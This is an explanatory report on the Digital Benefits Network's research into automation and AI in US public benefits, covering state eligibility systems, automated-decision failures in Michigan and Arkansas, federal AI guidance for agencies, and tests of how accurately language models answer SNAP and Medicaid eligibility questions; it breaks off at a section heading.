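# The Digital Benefits Network's research on AI and automation in public benefits

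## What the Digital Benefits Network studies and how states automate benefits

The Digital Benefits Network (DBN) is a research team at Georgetown University's Beeck Center for Social Impact + Innovation, which works with state and local governments on digital services. The team studies the websites where people in the United States apply for public benefits, the records agencies check, and the software that determines who qualifies. It covers food assistance (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, and the WIC program for women, infants and children), public health coverage (Medicaid and the related children's program, CHIP), cash aid through Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), child care subsidies and unemployment insurance. According to the Beeck Center's review of 2025, the center merged the DBN at the start of 2026 with two sister networks, one for government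 digital teams and one for state chief data officers, to form the Digital Government Network.

The Beeck Center's *Digital Benefits Network* page names six staff members, two of them student analysts. The team works with outside organizations on larger projects. It is working with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to adapt NIST's identity guidelines to SNAP and Medicaid. It has also interviewed users of benefits websites in a project with the Public Policy Lab, a nonprofit design group. The DBN's readers are mainly people who run benefit programs, and they supply many of the questions it studies through discussion groups it hosts.

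AI is one part of this work. The DBN's standing research programs cover digital identity and Rules as Code, the practice of publishing an official version of legal rules in a form that computers can run. The team has also tested whether large language models can help write such code. Other parts of the Beeck Center publish on AI separately. In the center's *2025 Impact Report*, fellow Andrew Merluzzi argues that chatbots are becoming where people first ask about benefits, so agencies should put their rules on stable web pages that chatbots can read.

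### Why rules and software differ by state

Congress sets the framework for SNAP and Medicaid and supplies much of the money, but 56 states and territories run the programs, often with counties doing the daily work. Federal law leaves them choices, such as whether to use broad-based categorical eligibility, which lets a state relax SNAP's limit on savings and other assets for many households. Indiana recently stopped using it, so its caseworkers have more assets to verify and, as the Beeck Center's *State Responses to H.R. 1* (2026) notes, more chances to make a mistake.

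Programs also define household and income differently. SNAP counts everyone who lives together and buys and prepares food together as a household, while for most Medicaid applicants the household is the taxpayer plus the dependents on the tax return. A woman who lives with her brother and buys and prepares food with him can therefore have a household of two for SNAP and one for Medicaid on the same application. Child support counts as income for SNAP but not for Medicaid.

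Over decades, states have built or bought software to apply these rules. The DBN's fullest account of these systems is the Beeck Center's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems*, a series based on interviews in seven states. The researchers found that some states in the same region, with similar populations, had entirely different staff and technology. Some states still run parts of their systems in COBOL, a business programming language more than half a century old. The consulting firm Deloitte holds contracts to develop eligibility systems in 25 states.

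Many states have tried to combine the programs in an integrated eligibility and enrollment (IEE) system, which lets people apply for several benefits in one process. In 2025 the nonprofit Code for America counted 35 states with a single application for three or more programs. Some of these states use one system to handle every program, while others send the applicant's answers to a separate system for each. One state leader described the state's arrangement to the DBN as "bits and pieces that are strung together with human glue."

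### One application from submission to renewal

Suppose a mother who has just lost her job applies online for SNAP and Medicaid for herself and her son. The steps below follow the functions that the DBN sets out in the Beeck Center's primer in the series (2025), though details vary by state.

She opens the state's website, which will probably require her to create an account. It may also ask her to prove who she is, for example by answering questions drawn from records about her past. Software handles all of these steps, so if she gets stuck, the agency may never learn that she tried.

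After she completes the form and uploads her documents, the system looks for her in the state's master person index, if it has one. This database keeps one record per person and links it to every program that person has applied for. The system then queries outside sources. The Work Number, a commercial database run by Equifax, returns employment and income data. Federal systems return Social Security and immigration records, and another check shows whether she already receives benefits in another state.

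A rules engine, which is software that encodes each program's policy, applies the rules to the mother's data and produces an initial determination. A caseworker reviews it before it becomes final. The quality of that review depends on the data and the explanation that come with the determination. Leaders told the DBN that caseworkers in some states still type in wages by hand, and that entering weekly pay as biweekly can cause a wrong determination. One leader said caseworkers spend a lot of time trying to work out the reason for a result, according to the Beeck Center's final report in the series.

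After approval, the system sends a notice and, for SNAP, starts the payment. Renewal comes months later. For Medicaid, the software first tries to renew coverage using data the state already has. In 2023, states resumed renewals after a pandemic pause, and systems in 29 states turned out to be checking eligibility for the whole household instead of for each person. A child who still qualified could lose coverage because a parent no longer did. States wrongly cut off hundreds of thousands of children on CHIP, along with adults on Medicaid. The DBN classifies this as a translation error, meaning the code did not match the written rule.

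### What "automation" covers

Agencies use the word "automation" for technologies that work quite differently. Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that repeats clerical steps exactly as a user has specified them, without evaluating the case. *What the Digital Benefits Network is Reading on Automation* (Yi, 2023) gives the examples of assembling needed documents and scheduling tasks.

Coded eligibility rules determine whether someone qualifies for benefits. A programmer writes the legal test, such as a SNAP income limit for each household size, into a rules engine, which then always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Any error in the code repeats in every case it applies to, which is how one mistake about households could affect so many children.

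Predictive scoring uses patterns in past cases to estimate how likely something is. The usual example in benefits is fraud detection, where an agency gives each claim a risk score and investigates those with high scores. Yi's reading list includes a 2023 *Wired* series, mostly about European welfare agencies, that shows how changing the inputs alters a person's score.

Generative AI produces new text or other content in reply to a prompt. In Riverside County, California, the public agency First 5 Riverside is working with Nava Labs and Benefit Navigator to pilot an AI assistant that drafts benefit applications for caseworkers. It fills in forms from available data and flags missing information, and a person then reviews the application for approval. The Beeck Center's *AI Agents for Streamlining Safety Net Applications* summarizes a session about the project at FormFest 2025, an online conference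 on government forms. The presenters described their aims and what they had learned about winning caseworkers' trust. The summary contains no error rates, and the DBN is not running the pilot.

### Michigan and Arkansas

Yi explains that the DBN studies how agencies use technologies and automate decisions, "rather than focusing on a specific technology." The list cites failures in Michigan and Arkansas that show why the DBN takes this approach.

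Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $52 million system called MiDAS to look for fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it generated more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found a 93% error rate, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's results and that it had imposed large fines and penalties automatically, Bridge Michigan reported. The state accused about 40,000 people of fraud.

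A 2017 settlement in federal court required Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency to review each computer-generated case and to give workers proper notice and a chance to respond, Bridge Michigan reported. Claimants sought damages in a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, filed in 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could recover damages (Michigan Public, 2022), and the state then agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. The settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after March 9, 2015. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the class at about 3,000 people, while a news report in the AI Incident Database refers to a list of about 8,100 claimants. By either count, the settlement did not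 cover most of the people the state had accused.

Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care Medicaid would cover, and thousands of residents had their hours cut. Kevin De Liban, who sued the state over the algorithm and won, told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that officials had not projected how large the cuts would be. For more than a year and a half, he said, no one on staff could explain how the algorithm worked. This is one side's account, but his complaint that such formulas measure need poorly is consistent with evidence from elsewhere. In 2025, Upturn, a nonprofit research group, compared home-care algorithms in five states and found that the same person might qualify under one but not another.

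In both cases, people lost money or care because agencies acted on software output they hadn't checked or couldn't explain, and the harm didn't depend on whether the software learned from data. For this reason, the DBN uses legal scholar Rashida Richardson's broad definition of an automated decision system, which covers any computation used to "automate, analyze, aid, augment, and/or replace government decisions." The definition covers an IEE system even if a caseworker signs every determination. It also covers a simple spreadsheet, so agencies need another test to decide which tools deserve scrutiny. A federal memo, M-24-10, provided one with its category of "rights-impacting" AI.

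### Identity checks in online applications

The DBN has come closest to a national count in its work on the first step of an application. Since 2023, it has recorded which online applications require people to create an account or prove their identity. The latest edition, the Beeck Center's *2024 Edition* (2024), came out in December 2024 and covers 162 applications across six programs: SNAP, WIC, TANF, Medicaid, child care and unemployment insurance.

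Of those applications, 123 required an account. Forty-two, up from 37 a year earlier, required identity proofing, meaning active steps to show that applicants are who they say they are. Another 19 made it optional. Identity proofing was most common in unemployment insurance, where 24 state agencies used biometrics, typically an uploaded identity document plus a live selfie. Other programs relied mostly on questions about an applicant's records. Twenty-seven applications seemed to use security questions as the only safeguard besides a password, although NIST does not accept such questions for authenticating users.

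The placement of identity proofing matters as much as the method. Twenty-one applications put mandatory proofing before the form. The agency's figures for abandoned applications may not include eligible people who fail at that step, so the agency can believe its form works well while people give up before reaching it. Some states avoid this problem by checking identity later. Twelve unemployment applications appeared to do so only after the claim was submitted, up from four in 2023.

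The data mostly cover what applicants see on the screen. For most programs, the researchers clicked through the forms without submitting them. For unemployment insurance, they relied on public material such as claimant guides and contracts. They could not count how many people each requirement turned away. In 2025, the DBN and the Public Policy Lab held interviews about the burden on applicants in Arizona, New York and Massachusetts. One 61-year-old man described weeks of creating accounts, resetting passwords and verifying his identity to access unemployment benefits.

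### What state leaders said about AI

To learn more about the systems, the DBN interviewed 24 state employees in seven states between mid-July and mid-September 2025. It promised anonymity to the participants and their states.

Many of the states were considering AI, mostly for tasks surrounding the eligibility decision rather than the decision itself. These included answering questions by chatbot or phone, translating, sorting documents, helping caseworkers write case notes, and suggesting programs a person might qualify for. One state was exploring generative AI to write test scenarios. There is a need for this, since another state runs up to 400 scenarios by hand to check changes. The use closest to an eligibility decision was a chatbot that would screen people for potential eligibility using coded rules.

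The leaders were careful, and they had few large government projects to learn from. One described taking "baby steps" with a chatbot, releasing answers on a topic only after staff had validated them. Another state was waiting for guidance from a statewide AI task force. Federal approval also slows adoption. The Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP, requires states to submit a request before they use AI or other automation for certain tasks. The request must address bias and security and explain the effect on civil-service staff.

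Many of their requests were more basic, such as rules engines that policy staff could update themselves and results that caseworkers could trace. In one state, a change took about eight months to go live after staff identified it. *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (Sorrell, Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore devotes most of its technical recommendations to documentation, modular design and better testing.

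### How H.R. 1 adds pressure

The interviews began days after President Trump signed H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, on July 4, 2025. The law raises states' share of SNAP's administrative costs from 50 to 75 percent while giving them more records to match and more cases to process. It extends SNAP work requirements to adults up to age 64 and creates work requirements for Medicaid, which states must implement by January 1, 2027. It also requires many adults on Medicaid to renew every six months instead of every year.

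Several states worried most about the provision tied to the SNAP payment error rate, the share of benefit dollars that a state overpays or underpays. States with rates above 6 percent will have to pay 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs, starting between fiscal years 2028 and 2030, as the DBN explains in the Beeck Center's 2025 report on H.R. 1. States have never had to pay for SNAP benefits before. Around the time the law passed, the national rate was 10.93 percent and 43 states were above the threshold, according to Fox Business' *GOP's new landmark bill forces states to pay*. The National Governors Association's *SNAP Payment Accuracy* cites an estimate that two-thirds of states could each owe an additional $100 million a year.

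States also had little time to comply. Federal guidance on the SNAP work rules arrived in early October 2025, and the deadline was November 1. A state that needs eight months to change its software could not meet that deadline through software alone. Some states also faced paying for the same changes twice, in an old system and in its replacement.

This is a strong motive to automate, but the DBN's report on H.R. 1 names no state that planned to use AI in response to the law. Evidence of such plans came in 2026. Minnesota's governor proposed buying a combined policy manual that would support an AI chatbot for eligibility workers, according to a June 2026 dataset from the DBN's successor network. Axios reported that Florida lawmakers budgeted for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility. A policy analyst told Axios that states were giving some of the new recertification work to AI instead of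 staff. Maine instead set aside about $4.7 million, chiefly for 40 eligibility specialists and four supervisors, to lower its error rate.

Seven states out of 56 jurisdictions are too few to show how common any of this is. The leaders raised what they saw as important, so although the DBN writes that two states wanted simpler rules engines, the other five may have wanted them too. Because the interviews are anonymous, readers can't compare a leader's account with that state's error rate, vendor or court record. The DBN also spoke to officials and managers, who may know little of what denied applicants go through. The interviews are good evidence of how systems fail and why changes take so long, because the people who run the systems explained the mechanics in detail and leaders in different states described the same problems. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026)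 is more useful for a broad view. It found that nearly every state had launched some kind of AI pilot, and that states were not yet systematically measuring the impact.

### The Digital Government Hub

The DBN publishes its research on the Digital Government Hub, an online library that the Beeck Center runs. The American Public Human Services Association, a membership body for state and local agencies, helps choose the material on benefits. The library holds more than 1,500 items from over 400 organizations. Some are government working documents, such as contracts and executive orders, and others are reports and toolkits, many from nonprofits and universities. On its *Automation + AI* page, for example, the Beeck Center recommends two documents that the DBN did not write, a federal health department plan for AI in benefits and a report on SNAP by the association.

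The Hub is a curated collection that grows when its editors find something or someone submits it. It includes a county pilot whose sponsors spoke at a conference, but is unlikely to include a scoring tool that a state has never publicly described. The number of entries therefore doesn't show how many systems are in use, and a state missing from the library may still use automation. Finding undisclosed systems requires other methods, such as public-records requests. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group whose 2022 report is on Yi's reading list, filed such requests in Washington, D.C., and identified 29 automated decision-making systems across 20 agencies.

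## Checking which AI rules apply and deciding how to measure success

An agency that knows what software it runs still has to find out which rules cover a new AI tool. For benefits, most federal guidance on this traces back to a memo called M-24-10. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend money and manage technology, issued it on March 28, 2024. OMB rescinded the memo a year later but kept its main idea of sorting AI tools by their effect on people.

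### What M-24-10 required

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines AI as "rights-impacting" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organization. The decision or action must also have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. Agencies had to presume that certain listed uses were rights-impacting. These included deciding who can get or keep benefits, detecting fraud, assigning penalties and controlling who can log in to a benefits system. Only an agency's chief AI officer could overturn the presumption, and only with a documented risk assessment of the specific tool.

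The memo covered less software than the DBN's definition of an automated decision system. OMB left out robotic process automation and any system that only follows rules people have written. Some commenters on the draft asked OMB to add automated decision-making systems. In its reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB said it declined because such systems do not always use AI. The memo would therefore not have applied to the coding error that caused children to lose their health coverage in 2023, even if a federal agency had made it.

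For example, a federal agency that wanted a model to recommend which disability claims to deny first had to write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, risks, data and expected benefit, measured by outcomes such as shorter waits. It then had to test the model in conditions close to real use. If the vendor would not share the model, staff could submit sample cases and check the answers. Someone who had not helped develop the system had to review the results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the tool.

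After launch, the agency had to keep monitoring the model and review its risks at least once a year. It had to describe the tool publicly in plain language and train staff to watch for automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. Because the tool was rights-impacting, the agency also had to compare the tool's performance across demographic groups and consult affected communities. It had to notify people when use of the AI led to a decision against them and, where practicable, offer a human review on appeal and a way to opt out of the AI. An agency that had not adopted these practices by December 1, 2024, had to stop using the tool unless it had an extension or a waiver.

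The chief AI officer could waive a practice for one tool after determining in writing that following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Agencies had to recertify waivers every year and publish a summary of each, as far as the law allowed. They also had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and, from 2024, mark the rights-impacting ones.

### Two objections to the draft

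OMB had published a draft in November 2023, and some experts thought it would slow down useful, low-risk tools. Stanford RegLab (2023) sent OMB a letter signed by the lab's director, Daniel Ho, Code for America founder Jennifer Pahlka, and others. The signers feared that agencies would have to apply the full set of practices to any AI in a benefits program. That could include search tools and optical character recognition (OCR), which turns scanned documents into text. As an extreme example, they noted that the Postal Service could not let people opt out of the digit recognition it uses to sort mail.

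The signers also argued that delay does harm because existing systems already fail people. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment claims paid on time fell from 97% to below 60%. They added that human decisions on SNAP eligibility contain errors 44% of the time. This figure comes from USDA's case and procedural error rate, which covers decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits and counts procedural faults, so it does not show that agencies wrongly turned away 44% of applicants.

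Advocates wanted stronger safeguards. In its comments, the National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group, stressed the need for accountability when agencies use AI in public benefits. The Arkansas home-care cuts show why accountability matters, because staff could not explain them to the people who lost hours. Other commenters feared that a waiver could let an agency skip notices that due process requires. Some wanted OMB to abolish waivers or ban certain uses.

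OMB made concessions to both sides. It adjusted its definitions, let agencies use their existing appeals processes and clarified that negative public feedback did not require them to shut down a tool. These changes addressed much of RegLab's concern, since a scanner's output is seldom the principal basis for a denial. But OMB kept the presumption for benefits decisions and left agencies to decide whether it covered a scanner. For the advocates, OMB added the yearly recertification and public summaries of waivers, and confirmed that the memo did not replace existing legal duties to give notice, but it refused to ban any use.

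### How the approach reached states

M-24-10 never bound the state agencies that run SNAP and Medicaid. A few commenters had asked OMB to extend the memo to those agencies by attaching conditions to federal funds. OMB replied that federal financial assistance was outside the memo's scope, though it encouraged federal agencies to consider the memo's practices when setting award criteria.

On April 29, 2024, two departments issued guidance extending the approach to states. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024) published a plan for the benefits it funds and called its recommendations "not mandatory." The Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2024) published a framework for SNAP, WIC and 14 other nutrition programs. Both used OMB's definition of rights-impacting AI and added lists of lower-risk uses, which gave states much of the clarity that RegLab wanted for federal agencies.

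USDA advised that AI should not deny, reduce or end benefits by itself. A trained person with the authority to override the AI should check each recommended denial, not just confirm that a batch of cases ran correctly. USDA also warned that a reviewer can become a "rubber stamp," so staff who check a tool's benefit calculations should know how to do them without it. States should be able to switch off an AI function quickly if it starts causing harm.

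### What applies in late 2026

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that led to M-24-10 and both departments' guidance. A new order that month, reproduced by CustomsMobile, directed officials to review every policy adopted under the old one. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

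The new memo merges rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one "high-impact" category. The test is still whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect, and agencies must still presume that AI used to decide on benefits is high-impact. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that OMB also kept the chief AI officers, governance boards and inventories. Agencies had a year to document seven practices: testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback.

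OMB no longer requires agencies to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them, or to offer a general opt-out. People can still appeal, but someone who doesn't know that a model was involved is less likely to challenge its output. Agencies can also exempt small, short pilots from the seven practices if the chief AI officer approves, though participants should be able to opt out when possible.

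The status of the HHS and USDA documents is less clear. AGORA, a database of AI policies, marks M-24-10 as defunct but lists both departments' documents as enacted. However, the documents rely on a revoked order and a rescinded memo, and the "enacted" label doesn't show that either department still follows them. A state can use them as a checklist, but should ask its federal program office before treating them as current policy.

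For SNAP, a separate memo matters more because it requires states to get approval before using AI. USDA's Food and Nutrition Service first issued it in January 2024, according to APHSA's *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024), and revised it a month after Trump revoked the Biden order. USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) also applies this requirement to any automation it does not list, and tells states to notify the agency of major changes, such as bots that process routine reports. States requesting approval must also explain how they will audit individual actions when someone appeals. The Food and Nutrition Service became the Food and Nutrition Administration on June 1, 2026.

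States may have their own rules. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, issued an executive order on AI in 2023 that covers accuracy, transparency, fairness, security and employee empowerment. His communications director told Axios' *AI+ Government* that any further purchases of AI tools would follow it. The state's agencies had tested AI for drafting messages, summarizing public feedback and analyzing permit data. None of these tasks involves deciding who gets benefits.

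In this area, the DBN has catalogued and summarized the federal documents on the Digital Government Hub. The Hub's entry for OMB's M-24-10 describes its "new agency requirements" without mentioning that they have ended, so users should check the dates. The memo that replaced M-24-10 has its own entry.

### Three tools under the rules

The two OMB memos apply directly only to federal agencies, but they are useful for thinking about a state's tools. The table compares the OMB memos with USDA's SNAP memo, which is addressed to states.

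| Tool | M-24-10 (rescinded) | M-25-21 (current) | SNAP memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document scanner | Usually not rights-impacting | Usually not high-impact | Notify USDA if it works like Kentucky's |
| Caseworker's policy chatbot | Depends on how staff use the answers | Depends on how staff use the answers | Request approval |
| Model that flags cases for denial | Rights-impacting | High-impact if the flag is a principal basis for the denial | Request approval |

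USDA and HHS both put optical character recognition (OCR) among their lower-risk uses. In Kentucky, software scans and uploads verification documents, and a worker then assigns them to a case. The risk is higher if a scanner reads the wages on a pay stub and sends the number straight to the rules engine, because a misread digit could decide the case if nobody checks it.

The chatbot is harder to classify. Both departments warn that a tool answering caseworkers' questions could affect people's rights if it leads to more wrong information or more denials. HHS puts a chatbot in its lowest tier if it points to a section of the policy manual that caseworkers must check before proceeding. The same chatbot could therefore belong in different tiers in two offices, depending on whether staff have the time and instructions to check the source.

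The denial model is the clearest case. USDA and HHS treat a tool that recommends eligibility decisions as rights-impacting even when a caseworker makes the final decision. M-24-10's presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" a benefits decision, while M-25-21's covers only AI that is a principal basis for one. This change gives an agency more room to argue that the caseworker's review was the real basis. But OMB also states that a tool can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a reviewer does not settle the question.

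### Counting tools or measuring results

Complying with these rules doesn't show that a tool helps anyone. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, published by the Beeck Center in September 2026, argues that governments pay too much attention to how many AI systems they have. The federal inventory for 2025 listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because the paperwork is so hard.

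In the article, Andrew Merluzzi and coauthors argue that too much government AI is used to look for fraud and noncompliance. They propose that states measure faster approvals, fewer wrongful denials, shorter waits and less burden on applicants. They consider a system a failure if it catches more fraud but also cuts off eligible people. OMB's impact assessments already require evidence of a tool's expected benefit, but an agency can meet that requirement with a measure of cost savings.

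The evidence for a focus on fraud is weaker than the Beeck Center suggests. About half of recent federal AI uses support internal work such as finance, human resources and facilities, rather than fraud detection. The Beeck Center gives no overall share for fraud and relies on examples. One is the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which uses about 250 AI models and 500 staff to help review 4 to 5 million claims a day. Those claims come mostly from doctors, hospitals and other providers, so the example is weak evidence of how agencies treat people who apply for benefits.

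The article's example of a better approach is Wisconsin, where the department that licenses nurses, contractors and cosmetologists used AI to speed up its work. In 2023 and 2024, the department issued 35% more licenses than in any previous two-year period. The article links this increase to an estimated $54 million in extra wages for people who started work sooner.

A 35% rise in licenses after the change doesn't show that AI caused the increase. More people may have applied, or the department may have hired staff or simplified its rules. The number of licenses also doesn't measure waiting time. If an office receives 100 applications a week and takes six weeks to process each one, it will eventually issue 100 licenses a week. If applications rise to 135 and processing still takes six weeks, it will eventually issue 35% more licenses with no change in waiting time. The wage estimate depends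 on the same missing evidence, because it assumes people would have started work later without the change.

A better test would compare the number of days from a complete application to a decision, before and after the department introduced the tool. Introducing it for some professions first would help separate its effect from that of other changes. The department would also need to check that faster decisions had not led to more mistakes.

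### The case for finding errors

Error detection can also serve applicants, because reviewing cases before payment can catch underpayments as well as overpayments. The H.R. 1 penalties for SNAP payment errors give states a reason to invest in error detection. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving SNAP to avoid the penalties. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated pre-payment reviews to test whether AI could help.

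The study compares two ways to direct reviewers. A risk model ranks cases by the chance of a payment error but doesn't identify where in the case the error might be. A large language model would read the case file and flag a specific problem, such as wages that don't match a pay stub, but it could not find income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on federal quality control records from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, then simulated both methods on cases from 2024. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

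Chohlas-Wood assumed, without having a language model read any case files, that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be correct. The study also assumed that reviewers would spend five minutes on each flag and fix 80% of the real errors flagged. At that rate, a reviewer would correct almost eight errors an hour. Without flags, the study allows ten minutes to check one part of a case, such as earned income, with a 50% chance of fixing any errors there. That reviewer would correct errors in at most three parts an hour, even if every part contained one.

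Much of the advantage therefore comes from the assumptions. In one state the study describes, experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes, while the simulation would allow 20. Chohlas-Wood found that AI kept its cost advantage across a wide range of assumptions, including different review times. This is a good reason to run a pilot, but the study calls generative AI's effectiveness at finding SNAP errors "largely unproven."

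The simulation also doesn't address the Beeck Center's main concern. The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits, so wrongly rejecting a family does not raise a state's rate. Under the new penalties, a state could even benefit from being too strict. States already review samples of denials for the case and procedural error rate, but H.R. 1 doesn't tie cost-sharing to that rate. A state piloting AI flags would need to track both rates and record how long applicants wait, since an extra check before payment can delay food benefits for people who qualify.

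## Testing whether a language model answers eligibility questions correctly

Before an agency gives applicants or caseworkers a chatbot, it has to find out whether the chatbot's answers are right. The DBN tested this with the Massive Data Institute, another research group at Georgetown University. They published the results in March 2025 in the Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which describes four experiments with SNAP and Medicaid policy. The first two tested whether large language models (LLMs) could answer eligibility questions, and the other two tested whether they could turn policy into rules and code.

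The researchers began in June 2024, during DBN's Policy2Code Prototyping Challenge, and finished in February 2025. They covered SNAP and Medicaid in California, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas, plus SNAP in Alaska and Medicaid in Oklahoma. They used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API and the web versions of ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and Gemini (running Gemini 1.5 Flash), so the scores reflect what 2024 models could do.

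### Questions without a manual

In the first experiment, the researchers asked the models questions without supplying any policy documents, as a member of the public might. Some prompts asked for all of a program's eligibility criteria in one state, and others for a single criterion, such as income. The rest described a situation, such as being out of work, caring for foster children or already receiving another benefit. ChatGPT and Gemini could search the internet, while GPT-4o had only its training data.

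The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The three models did about equally well, averaging 4.1 to 4.3 for being current and specific to the state, 2.8 to 3.0 for completeness and 4.3 to 4.6 for relevance to the question.

Under the scoring guide, a 4 on the first measure means only that more of the answer was right than wrong. An answer could score a 4 even if it gave an outdated income limit, which might be the one fact the person needed. Answers to questions about a specific income scored lowest on this measure, at 3.8, because the models struggled to give current limits and compare them with the figures in the question. The models often sounded confident when they were wrong. Answers to requests for every criterion scored 2.0 for completeness, compared with 3.1 for requests about one criterion.

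### What a complete answer needs

One prompt was a question about whether someone in Alaska with a gross monthly income of $1,975 and a net monthly income of $1,760 could get SNAP. Gross income is a household's countable income before deductions, and net income is what remains after them. USDA sets the gross limit at 130% of the poverty level and the net limit at 100%. GOBankingRates' *Food Stamps* lists Alaska's gross limit from October 2023 to September 2024 as $1,973 for one person and $2,670 for two. Dividing these by 1.3 gives net limits of about $1,518 and $2,054.

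The question leaves out household size, which decides the answer. A person living alone would be $2 over the gross limit and about $242 over the net limit. A two-person household with the same income would pass both tests. *Food Stamp Income & Benefit Tables* (2024), from the food bank HPFB, explains that most households have to pass both tests, but one with an elderly member or a member who receives certain disability payments has to pass only the net test. That exception would not help the person living alone, who fails the net test too.

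Eligibility depended on savings as well as income, because Alaska did not use broad-based categorical eligibility. The National Center for Children in Poverty's *SNAP profile Alaska* (2024) gives the savings limit as $2,750.

The correct answer also depends on the date, because the income limits change. New limits took effect on October 1, 2024, partway through the study, under USDA's *SNAP – Fiscal Year 2025 Cost-of-Living Adjustments* (2024). Since October 2026, the net limit for one person in Alaska has been $1,663, so the gross limit should be about $2,162. Someone living alone on the income in the prompt would now pass the gross test but fail the net test, and a chatbot that checked only gross income would wrongly tell them they qualify.

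A good reply would start with a question about how many people live and eat together, then give both limits and the dates they cover. The experiment scored replies to single prompts, so including the question did not improve a model's score.

### Supplying the state's manual

In the second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o the official policy through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a chosen set of documents and passes the relevant parts to the model. They downloaded each state's policy documents and merged them into one PDF per program. Software split the text into chunks because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

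Next, the software converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a passage about "earnings" can match a question about "wages." The software also converted the question into an embedding, and a search tool called FAISS found the chunks with the closest embeddings. GPT-4o received those chunks with the question and wrote an answer.

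The model receives only the passages of the manual that the search finds, so it can answer completely only if the search finds every relevant one. These passages may be hundreds of pages apart, as California's SNAP manual is 1,395 pages long.

The researchers used 19 prompts for each of 12 combinations of state and program, which produced 228 answers. The prompts asked for summaries, for the logic of eligibility, or for what would determine whether a particular person qualified. The table shows the average scores out of 5.

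| State | SNAP accuracy | SNAP completeness | SNAP relevance | Medicaid accuracy | Medicaid completeness | Medicaid relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 4.84 | 3.00 | 3.68 | – | – | – |
| California | 4.16 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 5.00 | 2.58 | 3.84 |
| Georgia | 4.26 | 1.74 | 2.63 | 4.63 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| Michigan | 4.32 | 1.95 | 2.74 | 4.53 | 2.95 | 4.42 |
| Oklahoma | – | – | – | 4.58 | 2.32 | 3.58 |
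| Pennsylvania | 4.68 | 2.47 | 3.05 | 4.32 | 2.58 | 3.47 |
| Texas | 4.21 | 2.32 | 3.16 | 4.58 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

GPT-4o mostly gave accurate information but left a lot out. Of its 228 answers, 203 scored 4 or 5 for accuracy, but only 44 did for completeness (counts calculated from the published percentages). None of the 19 answers about SNAP in Michigan scored 4 or 5 for completeness.

### How retrieval goes wrong

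The worst answer in Georgia was to a simple request for the state's SNAP eligibility criteria. GPT-4o replied that applicants had to be 53 to 59 years old, live with someone under 18, be fit for work and enroll voluntarily in the SNAP Works program. It also listed "receiving SNAP assistance" as a condition, so people would already have to be on SNAP to qualify for it. The raters gave the answer the lowest score on all three measures.

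These look like the rules for one group of people who volunteer for Georgia's job program. The search probably ranked a passage about this group close to the question because it contained words such as "eligible" and "criteria." If the heading that named the group was in another chunk, GPT-4o could not tell that the rules did not apply to everyone. The researchers saw a related problem in a later experiment, where GPT-4o tended to answer as if the retrieved text contained the needed information even when it did not.

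Retrieval can also produce an answer that is accurate but not very useful. When asked to summarize Pennsylvania's SNAP policy without skipping important details, GPT-4o mentioned boarders and temporary jobs with the Census Bureau. The answer scored 5 for accuracy but 1 each for completeness and relevance.

How people phrase questions is another risk. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) tested search tools that match words and found they could look reliable on questions in an agency's own terms but fail on the plain language people type. Adding related terms to the search fixed part of the problem. The DBN's system matched meanings, so it may be less prone to this, but many of its test prompts used official phrases such as "eligibility criteria." An agency should test its chatbot with questions in applicants' own words.

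### How much the scores can show

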